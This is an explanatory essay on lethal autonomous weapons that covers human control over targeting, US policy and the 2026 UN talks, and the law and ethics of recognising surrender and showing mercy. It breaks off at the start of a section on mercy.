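# Lethal autonomous weapons and the human in the loop: surrender, mercy and accountability

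## Weapons that choose their targets, and the rules on sparing people

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Suppose a soldier climbs out of a trench, drops his rifle and raises his hands in front of an armed ground robot of this kind. Its crew switched it on an hour ago and left, and nobody is watching its camera feed. An enemy soldier who saw his raised hands would have a legal duty not to shoot. Whether the robot shoots depends on what its sensors detect and what its engineers programmed it to look for. If it does shoot, nobody may ever know that the man had surrendered.

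Sources disagree about how close armies are to that scene. Activists quoted in Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet in large numbers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that no army has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Outsiders can seldom settle the matter because, as Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a given attack.

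### Who decides, and how long before impact

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack. A person *on* the loop can watch the weapon and stop it, but it will attack if they do nothing. A person *out* of the loop neither approves attacks nor supervises the weapon once it is active. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, relates these positions to the three classes that the United States military uses: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous. An on-the-loop weapon therefore counts as autonomous, but a remotely operated drone does not, even if it flies on autopilot, because a person decides whether to attack.

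The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation and does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers some old and simple machines as well as new ones. Five examples show the range.

| System | What settles that this target gets hit | The person's position | Time from the last human decision to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine (PMN-2, a Soviet anti-personnel mine) | The weight of a foot; the soldier who laid it chose only the place | Out | Days to decades |
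| Missile-defence gun (Phalanx, on warships) | In automatic mode, a computer that reads the speed and course of an incoming object | On | Possibly hours since the crew chose the mode, with seconds left to stop it |
| Remotely piloted drone (a first-person-view drone in Ukraine) | A commander's order and a pilot's steering | In | Seconds, or none |
| Loitering munition (Harpy, made in Israel) | A radar signal of a type programmed before launch | Out | Up to several hours |
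| Decision-support system (Maven Smart System, in US use) | A person who approves a target that software has proposed | In, at least formally | Minutes to days, depending on the weapon sent |

Of the five, the drone involves the most people. According to CSIS, a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who gives the order to attack. The pilot sees through the camera and can turn the drone away until the last moment, as long as the radio link holds. Armies want autonomy mainly because jamming, hills and distance can cut that link. A drone that loses it usually crashes or drifts off, but one that can find and hit a target by itself carries on.

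Phalanx and Harpy have been in service for decades with little public protest, partly because they target missiles and radar sets, which cannot surrender. The people operating a radar set can, but the Harpy has no means of detecting whether they want to. Other loitering munitions send pictures back to an operator who approves the dive, so a weapon's type does not establish what role a person plays in the attack. The mine is the oldest example of a device that kills people without anyone deciding on each death, and no one can surrender to it.

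Decision-support systems fit the scheme least well. The software proposes targets and a person formally decides, so the weapon falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But a person who has a minute to review each proposal and no independent way to check it may add very little to the decision. Bondar and Mande want to widen the definition for roughly this reason. They think the choice of target is moving from the munition to the software that directs it, so a rule that covers only the munition will miss that choice.

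### The duty to spare an enemy

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Two further rules protect enemy fighters. Both are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions for wars between states.

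Article 40 forbids anyone to order that there shall be no survivors, to threaten an enemy with this, or to conduct hostilities on that basis. The ban therefore covers how a force fights as well as what its officers order or announce. The offence is traditionally called denial of quarter, "quarter" being an old word for sparing a beaten enemy's life.

Article 41 protects the individual. It forbids attacks on a person who is recognised as *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", or who in the circumstances should be. A person is hors de combat in any of three conditions:

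- he is in the power of the enemy;
- he clearly expresses an intention to surrender;
- he is unconscious, or wounds or sickness have otherwise disabled him, so that he cannot defend himself.

In every case the protection lasts only while the person abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. The words "should be" matter a good deal for machines because they make the attacker responsible for what could be seen, even if he did not see it. The article also covers captors who cannot take their prisoners with them, as happens to small patrols. They must release the prisoners and take feasible precautions for their safety, and may not kill them because guarding them is inconvenient.

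The law requires a soldier to spare an enemy who surrenders, while mercy is the choice to spare one he could lawfully kill, such as an enemy soldier who is asleep, washing, or running away without having surrendered. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases an observer sees a soldier lower his rifle.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes breaking these rules a war crime. In wars between states, it is a crime to kill or wound a fighter who has surrendered unconditionally after laying down his arms or losing all means of defence. In civil wars, prosecutors can charge the killing of someone hors de combat as murder. Declaring that no quarter will be given is a crime in both kinds of war. The Statute applies only to human beings, so if a machine did the killing, a court would have to find a person responsible for it.

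The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties to the Rome Statute, and the United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I either. All three are still bound by the core of the two articles, because the Hague Regulations of 1907 already forbade killing an enemy who has surrendered and declaring that no quarter will be given, and states accept both bans as customary law binding on everyone.

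### What critics say disappears with the person

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a soldier who wants to give up no longer has anyone to surrender to, and that nobody is present who might spare an enemy when the law would allow killing him. They say that when the weapon kills someone who should have been spared, it may be that nobody can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. They also say that no witness comes home who could tell a court, a historian or the public what was done.

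They also claim that the engineers who decide in advance how the weapon behaves face different rewards and dangers from the soldiers they replace, and so have less reason to care whether it spares anyone.

Defenders of autonomous weapons dispute all of these criticisms. They point out that soldiers have shot men who had their hands up, often out of fear or revenge, which a machine does not feel. A machine's sensors may also leave a fuller record than a frightened witness could.

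### American policy

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomy in weapons of any large military power, and it does not ban autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the version now publicly available is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule requires designers to build these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that such judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to release an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgment, so the robot in the opening scene could meet the standard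 with no one at the screen.

The directive relies more on procedure to restrain these weapons. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. Supervised defensive systems such as Phalanx are among the exceptions, but only for use against materiel, so a weapon meant to target people would have to go through the review, though it could be approved. The directive does not cover mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 text revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems.

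On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated text appears to have become public by December, so the January 2023 version is the latest known.

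According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor (on the loop). It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That promise is stronger than what the 2023 directive contains, but a press statement is easier to withdraw than a directive. At the end of September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer,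 as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

American allies use similarly vague language. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, cites British policy, which refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles, which refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. An officer can't tell from these phrases whether someone has to be watching when an enemy tries to surrender.

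### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) did most of the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, characterised such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chairman told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument and leaves open whether that instrument would be binding.

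The draft that the chairman circulated in July shows what the experts had in mind on human control and accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, went through it in a working paper. The draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. It required human judgement and control, with specific measures for putting this into practice. It also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability bears most directly on accountability, because an investigator who cannot reconstruct what a weapon did is unlikely to find the person responsible. The adopted wording may differ in places, since UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption.

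The ICRC wanted the draft to go further and proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Such a ban would almost entirely remove the surrender problem, since the robot in front of the trench would be unlawful before anyone tried to surrender. By contrast, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

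Most states favoured a treaty. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC, quoted by Anews, described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding. An earlier vote on a broader text about military AI gives some idea of which states are resisting. In December 2025, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against that text and 167 states voted for it, as the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

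Fewer states were ready to start work inside the Convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states prepared to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, open negotiations. By the time it ended early on 21 November, around 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Ukraine, which has as strong a military interest in these weapons as any country, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження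 автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty argued that commanders cannot foresee what such weapons will hit, that accountability will suffer, and that armed groups and criminals will get hold of them unless states act early. The opponents' reasons are harder to establish, because much of what the press reported about them came from their critics. Campaigners accused Russia, more than any other state, of obstruction, and Alabama Public Radio said that both Russia and the United States wanted fewer limits on development. Türkiye itself argued, in effect, that existing law is enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have also argued that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals do.

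The conference gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Any one of the 128 parties can still block whatever the experts recommend by 2028.

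## Surrender in law, and whether a machine could accept it

The treaties that protect a surrendering soldier don't explain how he should surrender, and most military manuals don't either. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, tried to fill this gap for land warfare by comparing states' manuals with the few incidents that had caused disputes. He arrived at a test with three questions:

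- Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
- Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to notice?
- Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor?

If the answer to all three is yes, the enemy must not attack him. The test assumes a human captor, who can understand a gesture, give orders and lead a prisoner away. An autonomous weapon might understand the gesture but be unable to give orders or lead a prisoner away.

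### Showing an intention to stop fighting

The law presumes that an enemy soldier is a threat even during a lull, so he must act to overturn the presumption. Most manuals recognise laying down weapons and raising the hands as surrender. States disagree about what a white flag means. Buchan found that Belgium, Cameroon and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it only as a request to talk. The British manual first describes it as a request to talk, but adds that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it.

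At Goose Green, in the Falklands war of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines was surrendering while another kept fighting.

Retreating does not count as surrender. When critics objected that American forces had attacked retreating Iraqis in 1991, the Department of Defense answered that a retreating force can still turn and fight.

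An engineer could turn this state practice into a list of gestures for a weapon to detect, but some entries would cause problems. Under the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, a soldier taken by surprise may surrender by raising his arms even though he is still carrying a weapon. A machine that classed everyone with a rifle as hostile would shoot him. Someone would also have to decide before the battle whether a white flag counts as surrender. A machine built to the American manual would ignore the flag, even if the soldier waving it had been trained to surrender that way.

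An attacker usually has no duty to invite surrender, however hopeless the enemy's position. One exception covers people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, who must have a chance to surrender when they land. Civil wars may be another. Some lawyers think human rights law requires government forces to give the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, if they control the situation well enough to make arrests. Buchan thought this area of law too unsettled for firm conclusions. A machine used in such a situation might have to give a warning and wait for an answer.

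### What the attacker could have noticed

During the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences, then turned and filled in the trenches, burying Iraqi soldiers who had tried to surrender. The Department of Defense told Congress that soldiers cannot easily communicate or receive a surrender in the middle of a hard-fought battle, and that the issue was reasonableness. Buchan draws the same standard from the law. In Buchan's examples, a soldier attacking at speed and at night may not be expected to notice raised hands, but a commander who has the enemy pinned down has time to look, and should use night-vision goggles or good binoculars if they are at hand and using them would not compromise the operation.

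This standard explains why missiles and artillery are lawful even though no one can surrender to them. The person who fires must take feasible steps beforehand to check that the target is lawful, and courts judge him on the information reasonably available to him at the time. He has no general duty to give the enemy a chance to surrender first, and if someone puts up his hands while the shell is in the air, it may be too late to spare him.

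In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Wood defends autonomous weapons by arguing that critics have mistaken a rule about the use of weapons for a rule about weapons themselves. A rifle or a hand grenade cannot tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, and the law requires this only of the people who use it. Their duties vary with what they can perceive. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, for example, while a pilot strafing the same trench cannot. Wood would treat autonomous weapons the same way. A weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting would determine where and when a commander may use it, but would not make it unlawful everywhere.

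This argument needs to be read alongside the commander's duty to use the means he has, which the binoculars illustrate. Otherwise it could reward an army for buying weapons with poor sensors, since an army whose weapons detect less would seem to owe the enemy less. Under that duty, an army that owns a weapon with a surrender detector, or has an operator and a working video link available, would struggle to justify sending a weapon with neither against people. Wood allows for this to some extent, because he accepts that some missions do not justify the risks of a limited system.

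The comparison with artillery also weakens when the weapon stays near its target. A shell explodes within seconds or minutes of being fired, but the ground robot facing the man who has climbed out of his trench may have a clear view of him for as long as he stands there. A human soldier in the same position could not claim that he had failed to notice.

### Submission and custody

A person who has surrendered must keep obeying his captor's reasonable orders, such as to kneel, lie down or keep still, or he loses his protection. During the Falklands war, the director of the British army's legal services advised that troops who were still under fire could stay in their positions and require surrendering Argentines to come to them, provided this did not expose the Argentines to crossfire. In Mosul in 2017, Iraqi forces told Islamic State fighters who claimed to be surrendering to come out in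 small groups. The fighters refused, so their surrender was not unconditional, and they were planning a mass suicide attack.

To apply this stage, a machine would need to give orders and distinguish disobedience from confusion. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) includes a training problem for soldiers that shows how hard this can be. Forty enemy soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards your trench. At fifty metres, twenty of them start to run. They may be attacking or escaping fire from their own side, and it matters whether anyone told them to walk. If the context suggests a trick, the law permits shooting the runners, but not the other twenty if they clearly mean to surrender. A robot with no loudspeaker has not told anyone to walk, so it has no basis for treating the runners as disobedient.

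Someone also has to take the prisoners away, which most armed drones and robots cannot do. Under the American manual, surrender protects a person only if the other side can feasibly accept it, which might suggest that nobody can surrender to a machine that cannot detain him. Jasutis and colleagues reject that condition because it does not appear in Article 41, under which a soldier is hors de combat once he has clearly expressed his intention to surrender. Buchan points out that the rule of surrender forbids attacking the person but does not require anyone to detain him.

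Article 41(3) supports this reading because it requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of sixty prisoners whose four guards receive an order to return to the battle. The guards must leave the prisoners unharmed, even if the prisoners may well rejoin the enemy. The American manual also forbids refusing a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical.

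A machine that cannot hold prisoners is in a similar position to those guards. It must not attack the man, and the people who sent it must do what they can for his safety. This seems to require at least passing on his position and marking him as protected in whatever system the other weapons use, because otherwise the next drone may kill him.

*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by the American military law teachers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, argues that a soldier becomes a prisoner of war when he yields to a remotely operated drone, even an unarmed one, and that his captors then owe him food, shelter and medical care. Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to such drones. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the operator to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners, since he can see a surrendering soldier, acknowledge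 him and guide him to a collection point. Their argument that the captors control the prisoner depends on what the operator can do, so an autonomous machine would have to see, acknowledge and guide the soldier without an operator.

In a footnote to *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2015) raised a further problem, about release. If no troops are close enough to collect a soldier who has surrendered to a machine, he may rightfully rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Soldiers who knew this could surrender to machines and lose almost nothing by it, so their enemies might come to regard every such surrender as a trick. Sparrow thought that would be disastrous.

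### The Apache case

In 2007 an American Apache helicopter in Iraq attacked a truck carrying two insurgents. The crew radioed headquarters that the men had got out and wanted to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that the men "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew opened fire again and eventually killed them both. The exchange became public in October 2010, when WikiLeaks published classified American military logs.

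The lawyer's reasoning has some support. Because aircrews can't take anyone into custody, some lawyers hold that an attempt by ground troops to surrender to them never takes legal effect. Adam Roberts, a British scholar of the laws of war, called the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong", though he agreed that people on the ground have to make their surrender clear. According to Articles of War, the predominant view is that whether such a surrender takes effect depends on the circumstances of each case, and its two contributors prefer that view. That view also fits better with Article 41(3), which would have no purpose if protection depended on the captor's ability to keep a prisoner.

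If the strict view were correct, no one could surrender to an armed drone, whether a person or software controlled it. The Apache crew noticed the surrender and were unsure enough to ask about it. They went wrong because headquarters gave them a bad rule. If engineers had written the same rule into an autonomous weapon, every copy would have applied it without asking. The copies would apply a correct rule just as consistently, which is part of the case for such weapons.

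### Why surrender may be hard to recognise

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that recognising surrender would probably remain difficult for machines for several decades, though he doesn't claim they can never do it. The first difficulty he discussed was perception. A machine might find enemy soldiers by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it must also work out whether a soldier has dropped the weapon, left cover and put up his hands, perhaps in smoke or bad light.

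The meaning of a soldier's actions also depends on context. Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks that the machine ultimately has to recognise three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends his signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention matters because signalling surrender is like making a promise, in that a sincere signal, properly given, changes the soldier's status by itself. People are good at reading such intentions in one another, but Sparrow expected this to be extremely hard for machines.

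Wood replies that the law does not require mind-reading. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the surrendering soldier has to make himself understood. The recognised signals are also mostly acts that leave him less able to fight, and a machine can look for those acts. This seems right on the letter of the law, and it removes much of the difficulty that Sparrow found in context.

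Wood also claims that machines can already recognise such patterns reliably, but his evidence for this is much thinner. He cites two articles from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, and writes only that these guns "are claimed" to demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. He gives no error rate for soldiers who are partly hidden, poorly lit or too badly hurt to raise both arms. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so Sparrow's forecast of decades may well prove too pessimistic, but a claim about a sentry gun does not establish how often it would be wrong in battle.

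### Feigned surrender

An enemy who appears to surrender may also be lying. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of perfidy, the war crime of abusing an enemy's trust in the protections of the law. In 2003 Iraqis who had pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. Afterwards, according to Jasutis and colleagues, American soldiers were far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. In Sri Lanka in 2001, soldiers shot Tamil Tigers on sight. The head of the army said that the Tigers hid suicide bombers among people giving themselves up, so few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners.

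Sparrow argues that a weapon unable to detect perfidy would be very easy to fool. Enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever it approached and return to their guns when it left. If it did not record or transmit what it saw, perhaps nobody would find out.

Failing to detect a false surrender does not itself break the law, because the error spares someone the machine could have attacked. The army using the weapon suffers the consequences, so it has a reason to make the weapon less likely to hold fire. Soldiers in Iraq and Sri Lanka became less willing to hold fire after false surrenders. But a false surrender that destroys a robot kills none of its owner's soldiers, so the army can accept the risk of letting the robot wait and look again.

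### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose an autonomous weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, 50 of whom are surrendering. Its recogniser identifies 90% of those 50 and misreads 4% of the other 950 as surrendering.

The weapon therefore spares 45 of the 50 soldiers who are surrendering and attacks 5. It holds fire on 38 soldiers who are still fighting (4% of 950) and attacks the other 912. It is correct in 957 of 1,000 cases. A weapon with no recogniser, which attacked everyone, would have been correct in 950. An advertised accuracy of 95% would therefore be almost no help in judging how a weapon treats people who surrender.

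A recogniser of this kind usually produces a score, and its designers choose how high the score must be before the weapon holds fire. The table adds one stricter and one more lenient setting to the original.

| Setting | Surrendering people spared | Surrendering people attacked | Fighting soldiers on whom it holds fire | Fighting soldiers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 70%, misreads 2%) | 35 | 15 | 19 | 931 |
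| Original (catches 90%, misreads 4%) | 45 | 5 | 38 | 912 |
| Lenient (catches 98%, misreads 14%) | 49 | 1 | 133 | 817 |

Moving from the original setting to the lenient one saves four surrendering people and lets another 95 enemy soldiers escape attack for the moment. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, probably long before the battle and without knowing who will be in front of the weapon.

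Now suppose the enemy learns that raised hands stop the machine, and 200 of the 950 fighting soldiers fake surrender. If they are as convincing as the people really surrendering, the weapon spares 180 of them at its original setting. It also mistakes 30 of the other 750 for people surrendering. Including the 45 it correctly spares, it now holds fire on 255 people, and only 18% of them are really surrendering, down from 54%.

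The army might respond by choosing the strict setting. The weapon would still hold fire on 140 of the 200 pretenders, but it would attack 15 people who were really surrendering, three times as many as before. About 18% of the people it spared would be really surrendering, the same share as before. Honest and dishonest soldiers make the same gesture, so a higher threshold leads the weapon to attack more of both and does not help to separate them.

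The number of people the weapon wrongly kills depends on its setting, on how many people want to surrender, and on whether anyone takes them into custody. If the army is beaten and 500 of the 1,000 want to surrender, the weapon at its original setting attacks 50 of them. A man whom nobody takes into custody may meet such weapons repeatedly, and if each had an independent 90% chance of recognising him, he would have only a 59% chance of surviving five meetings. In practice the errors would not be independent, since whatever confused one machine would probably confuse another of the same type.

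Whether five wrongful attacks in fifty is acceptable depends on the standard used. Sparrow describes three and does not choose among them. The lowest requires the machine to do about as well as soldiers actually do, so this weapon would pass if soldiers in the same role shot five or more of the fifty. A stricter one requires it to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, as the law requires. The highest requires near-perfect recognition, on the ground that a surrendered person has a right not to be attacked and that machines do not share the limits of human eyes and attention. People who judge the rules of war by their results have reason to accept the lowest standard, because a machine that meets it adds no wrongful deaths and one that exceeds it saves lives. Sparrow thinks people who see protection as owed to each individual should demand a stricter standard.

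### Four ways around the problem

Sparrow considers several policies that might make recognizing surrender easier or unnecessary. An army could require the weapon to get a person's permission for each attack, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous. It would also be useless where jamming cuts the link or events move too fast for people to respond.

A second approach limits what the weapon attacks or what it fires. An autonomous weapon that fought only other unmanned machines would never have to recognise surrender, but few armies would pay for it. If a weapon attacked only soldiers who were firing at that moment, soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. This would be lawful, since holding fire to escape notice is not pretending to surrender. John Canning, an early American advocate of such limits, wanted machines that destroyed the enemy's weapons and spared the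 people, and suggested diamond-tipped saws for cutting up rifles. Sparrow doubts that this is practical. Disabling a tank's gun may kill the crew, and rubber bullets and gas can also kill.

Surrender beacons would make the person surrendering responsible for signalling it in a form the weapon can recognise. Every unit would carry a transmitter that, when switched on, sends an agreed signal that autonomous weapons must obey. This might work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but it is hard to imagine every infantryman carrying one, let alone every insurgent. For the beacon to solve the problem, states would also have to agree that autonomous weapons may keep attacking anyone who has not switched one on, whatever else he does. A soldier whose beacon was lost or out of power would then remain a lawful target even if he stood in the open with his hands up.

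Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting in which surrender is rare or easy to detect. A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Sparrow thinks machines might recognise these signals. He also thinks the problem barely arises between aircraft, because there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender. Wood, following the Red Cross commentary, says a pilot can signal surrender by waggling the wings, though he accepts that visual signals are often outdated when aircraft fight beyond sight of each other.

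This approach would keep autonomous weapons away from infantry in towns and jungles, whose surrender is the hardest to recognize. In practice it comes close to the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross proposed in Geneva.

### Forty minutes or several months

A heavy torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes before it strikes. If the target ship surrenders during that time, the torpedo will sink it anyway. Sparrow regards this as a tragedy and not a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target at launch and had shown no sign of giving up. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash" because the person who launches it can observe the few possible targets and little time passes before impact. That person can therefore check for surrender, and the weapon does not need to recognise it.

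An undersea drone sent to attack any military vessel it finds in a wide area is on a "long leash". A long leash makes it more likely that a target will surrender between launch and impact, although the chance does not grow in proportion to the time elapsed, because captors eventually take away people who have surrendered. The person who launched the drone also has little idea what any particular crew is doing when the drone strikes.

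Sparrow takes seriously the reply that only the odds have changed. On this view, the same person answers for the launch, so he may use the weapon if he has good reason to think it is very unlikely to hit anyone who has surrendered. Sparrow objects that if a soldier owes precautions to the particular person he is about to attack, an estimate covering all possible targets may not fulfill that duty, because the weapon could hit a crew that surrendered an hour ago without anyone having checked.

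Mines can't recognise surrender either, yet the law bans only some of them. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. The Hague rules of 1907 forbid free-floating naval contact mines that remain dangerous for more than an hour after release. Anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines are lawful. Sparrow ended undecided. He could see a case for letting the commander accept responsibility for the risk if it were low enough, but it still seemed wrong to him to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

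Wood holds that an autonomous weapon is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. It carries out a process, and the attack takes place when a person deploys it. This view keeps a person responsible but makes long deployments harder to defend. If the deployment is the attack, the commander has arguably attacked everyone who might meet the weapon's criteria before it stops, including people who will have surrendered by then. Sparrow, who drew this implication in 2015, thought one could avoid it by saying that the machine launches the attacks itself, but then there may be nobody to hold responsible for them.

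### Is it a denial of quarter?

Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. Arguably, fielding a weapon that cannot recognise surrender breaks this rule, because the commander knows, or should know, that soldiers may try to surrender to it and that it will kill them regardless. Sparrow finds the argument especially compelling for weapons that operate with little human supervision if nobody can surrender to a machine at all, but he does not accept that premise.

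On the opposing view, denying quarter requires an intention to leave no survivors, and a commander who sincerely wishes his weapon were better at recognising surrender has no such intention. He also has no general duty to offer the enemy a chance to give up, and nobody accuses artillery crews of denying quarter just because their shells can't detect surrender. Sparrow concludes that the answer depends on whether the rule requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

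The two sides are closer than this suggests. In an endnote, Wood accepts that Article 40 would rule out an autonomous weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant. He writes that all autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless commanders use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as for a single strike after which the weapon cannot attack the wounded.

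That concession is a problem for Wood's own main example. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city and compares bombing it with sending in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and, less reliably, weapons. The drone would kill three to five of the civilians inside, while the bomb would kill all of them, usually between five and ten. This is a good argument for the drone with regard to civilians, but Wood also expects it to kill every soldier in the building, and he gives it no means of recognising raised hands. Because the drone has to shoot people one after another, rather than killing everyone at once as the bomb does, some of those still alive would have time to surrender.

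A single strike on soldiers whom someone has just observed is therefore no more a denial of quarter than firing an artillery shell at them would be. Using a weapon that hunts people for hours and cannot recognise surrender looks very much like a denial of quarter, and a leading critic's argument and a defender's endnote support nearly the same conclusion. A weapon that recognises most surrenders falls in between. Its use is hard to describe as fighting on the basis that nobody will survive, so the better legal question is whether the commander took feasible precautions to protect people whose surrender it would fail to recognise.

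Even a breach of Article 40 might not lead to a conviction. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to declare that no quarter will be given, and a commander who switches on a weapon that cannot detect raised hands may not have made such a declaration.

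## The moral arguments from mercy and dignity

During the Second World War, some British soldiers at Anzio, on the Italian coast, spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed he was in their line of fire. They debated whether to shoot him, then scared him away instead. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

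The American political theorist Michael Walzer tells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* as a case of the "naked soldier", an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully shoot but some will not when they catch him off guard. Walzer approves of what the soldiers did. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), has more sympathy for the sergeant.

The German had not surrendered and was not wounded, so the law did not protect him, and sparing him was an act of mercy. A machine that recognised every surrender would still have shot him. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, has written that the laws of war explicitly require combatants to apply compassion. Heller, an international lawyer, replies that no rule obliges a soldier to spare a lawful target. Many critics of the weapons agree with him, so the case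 for mercy has to be a moral one.

### Changing one's mind at the last moment

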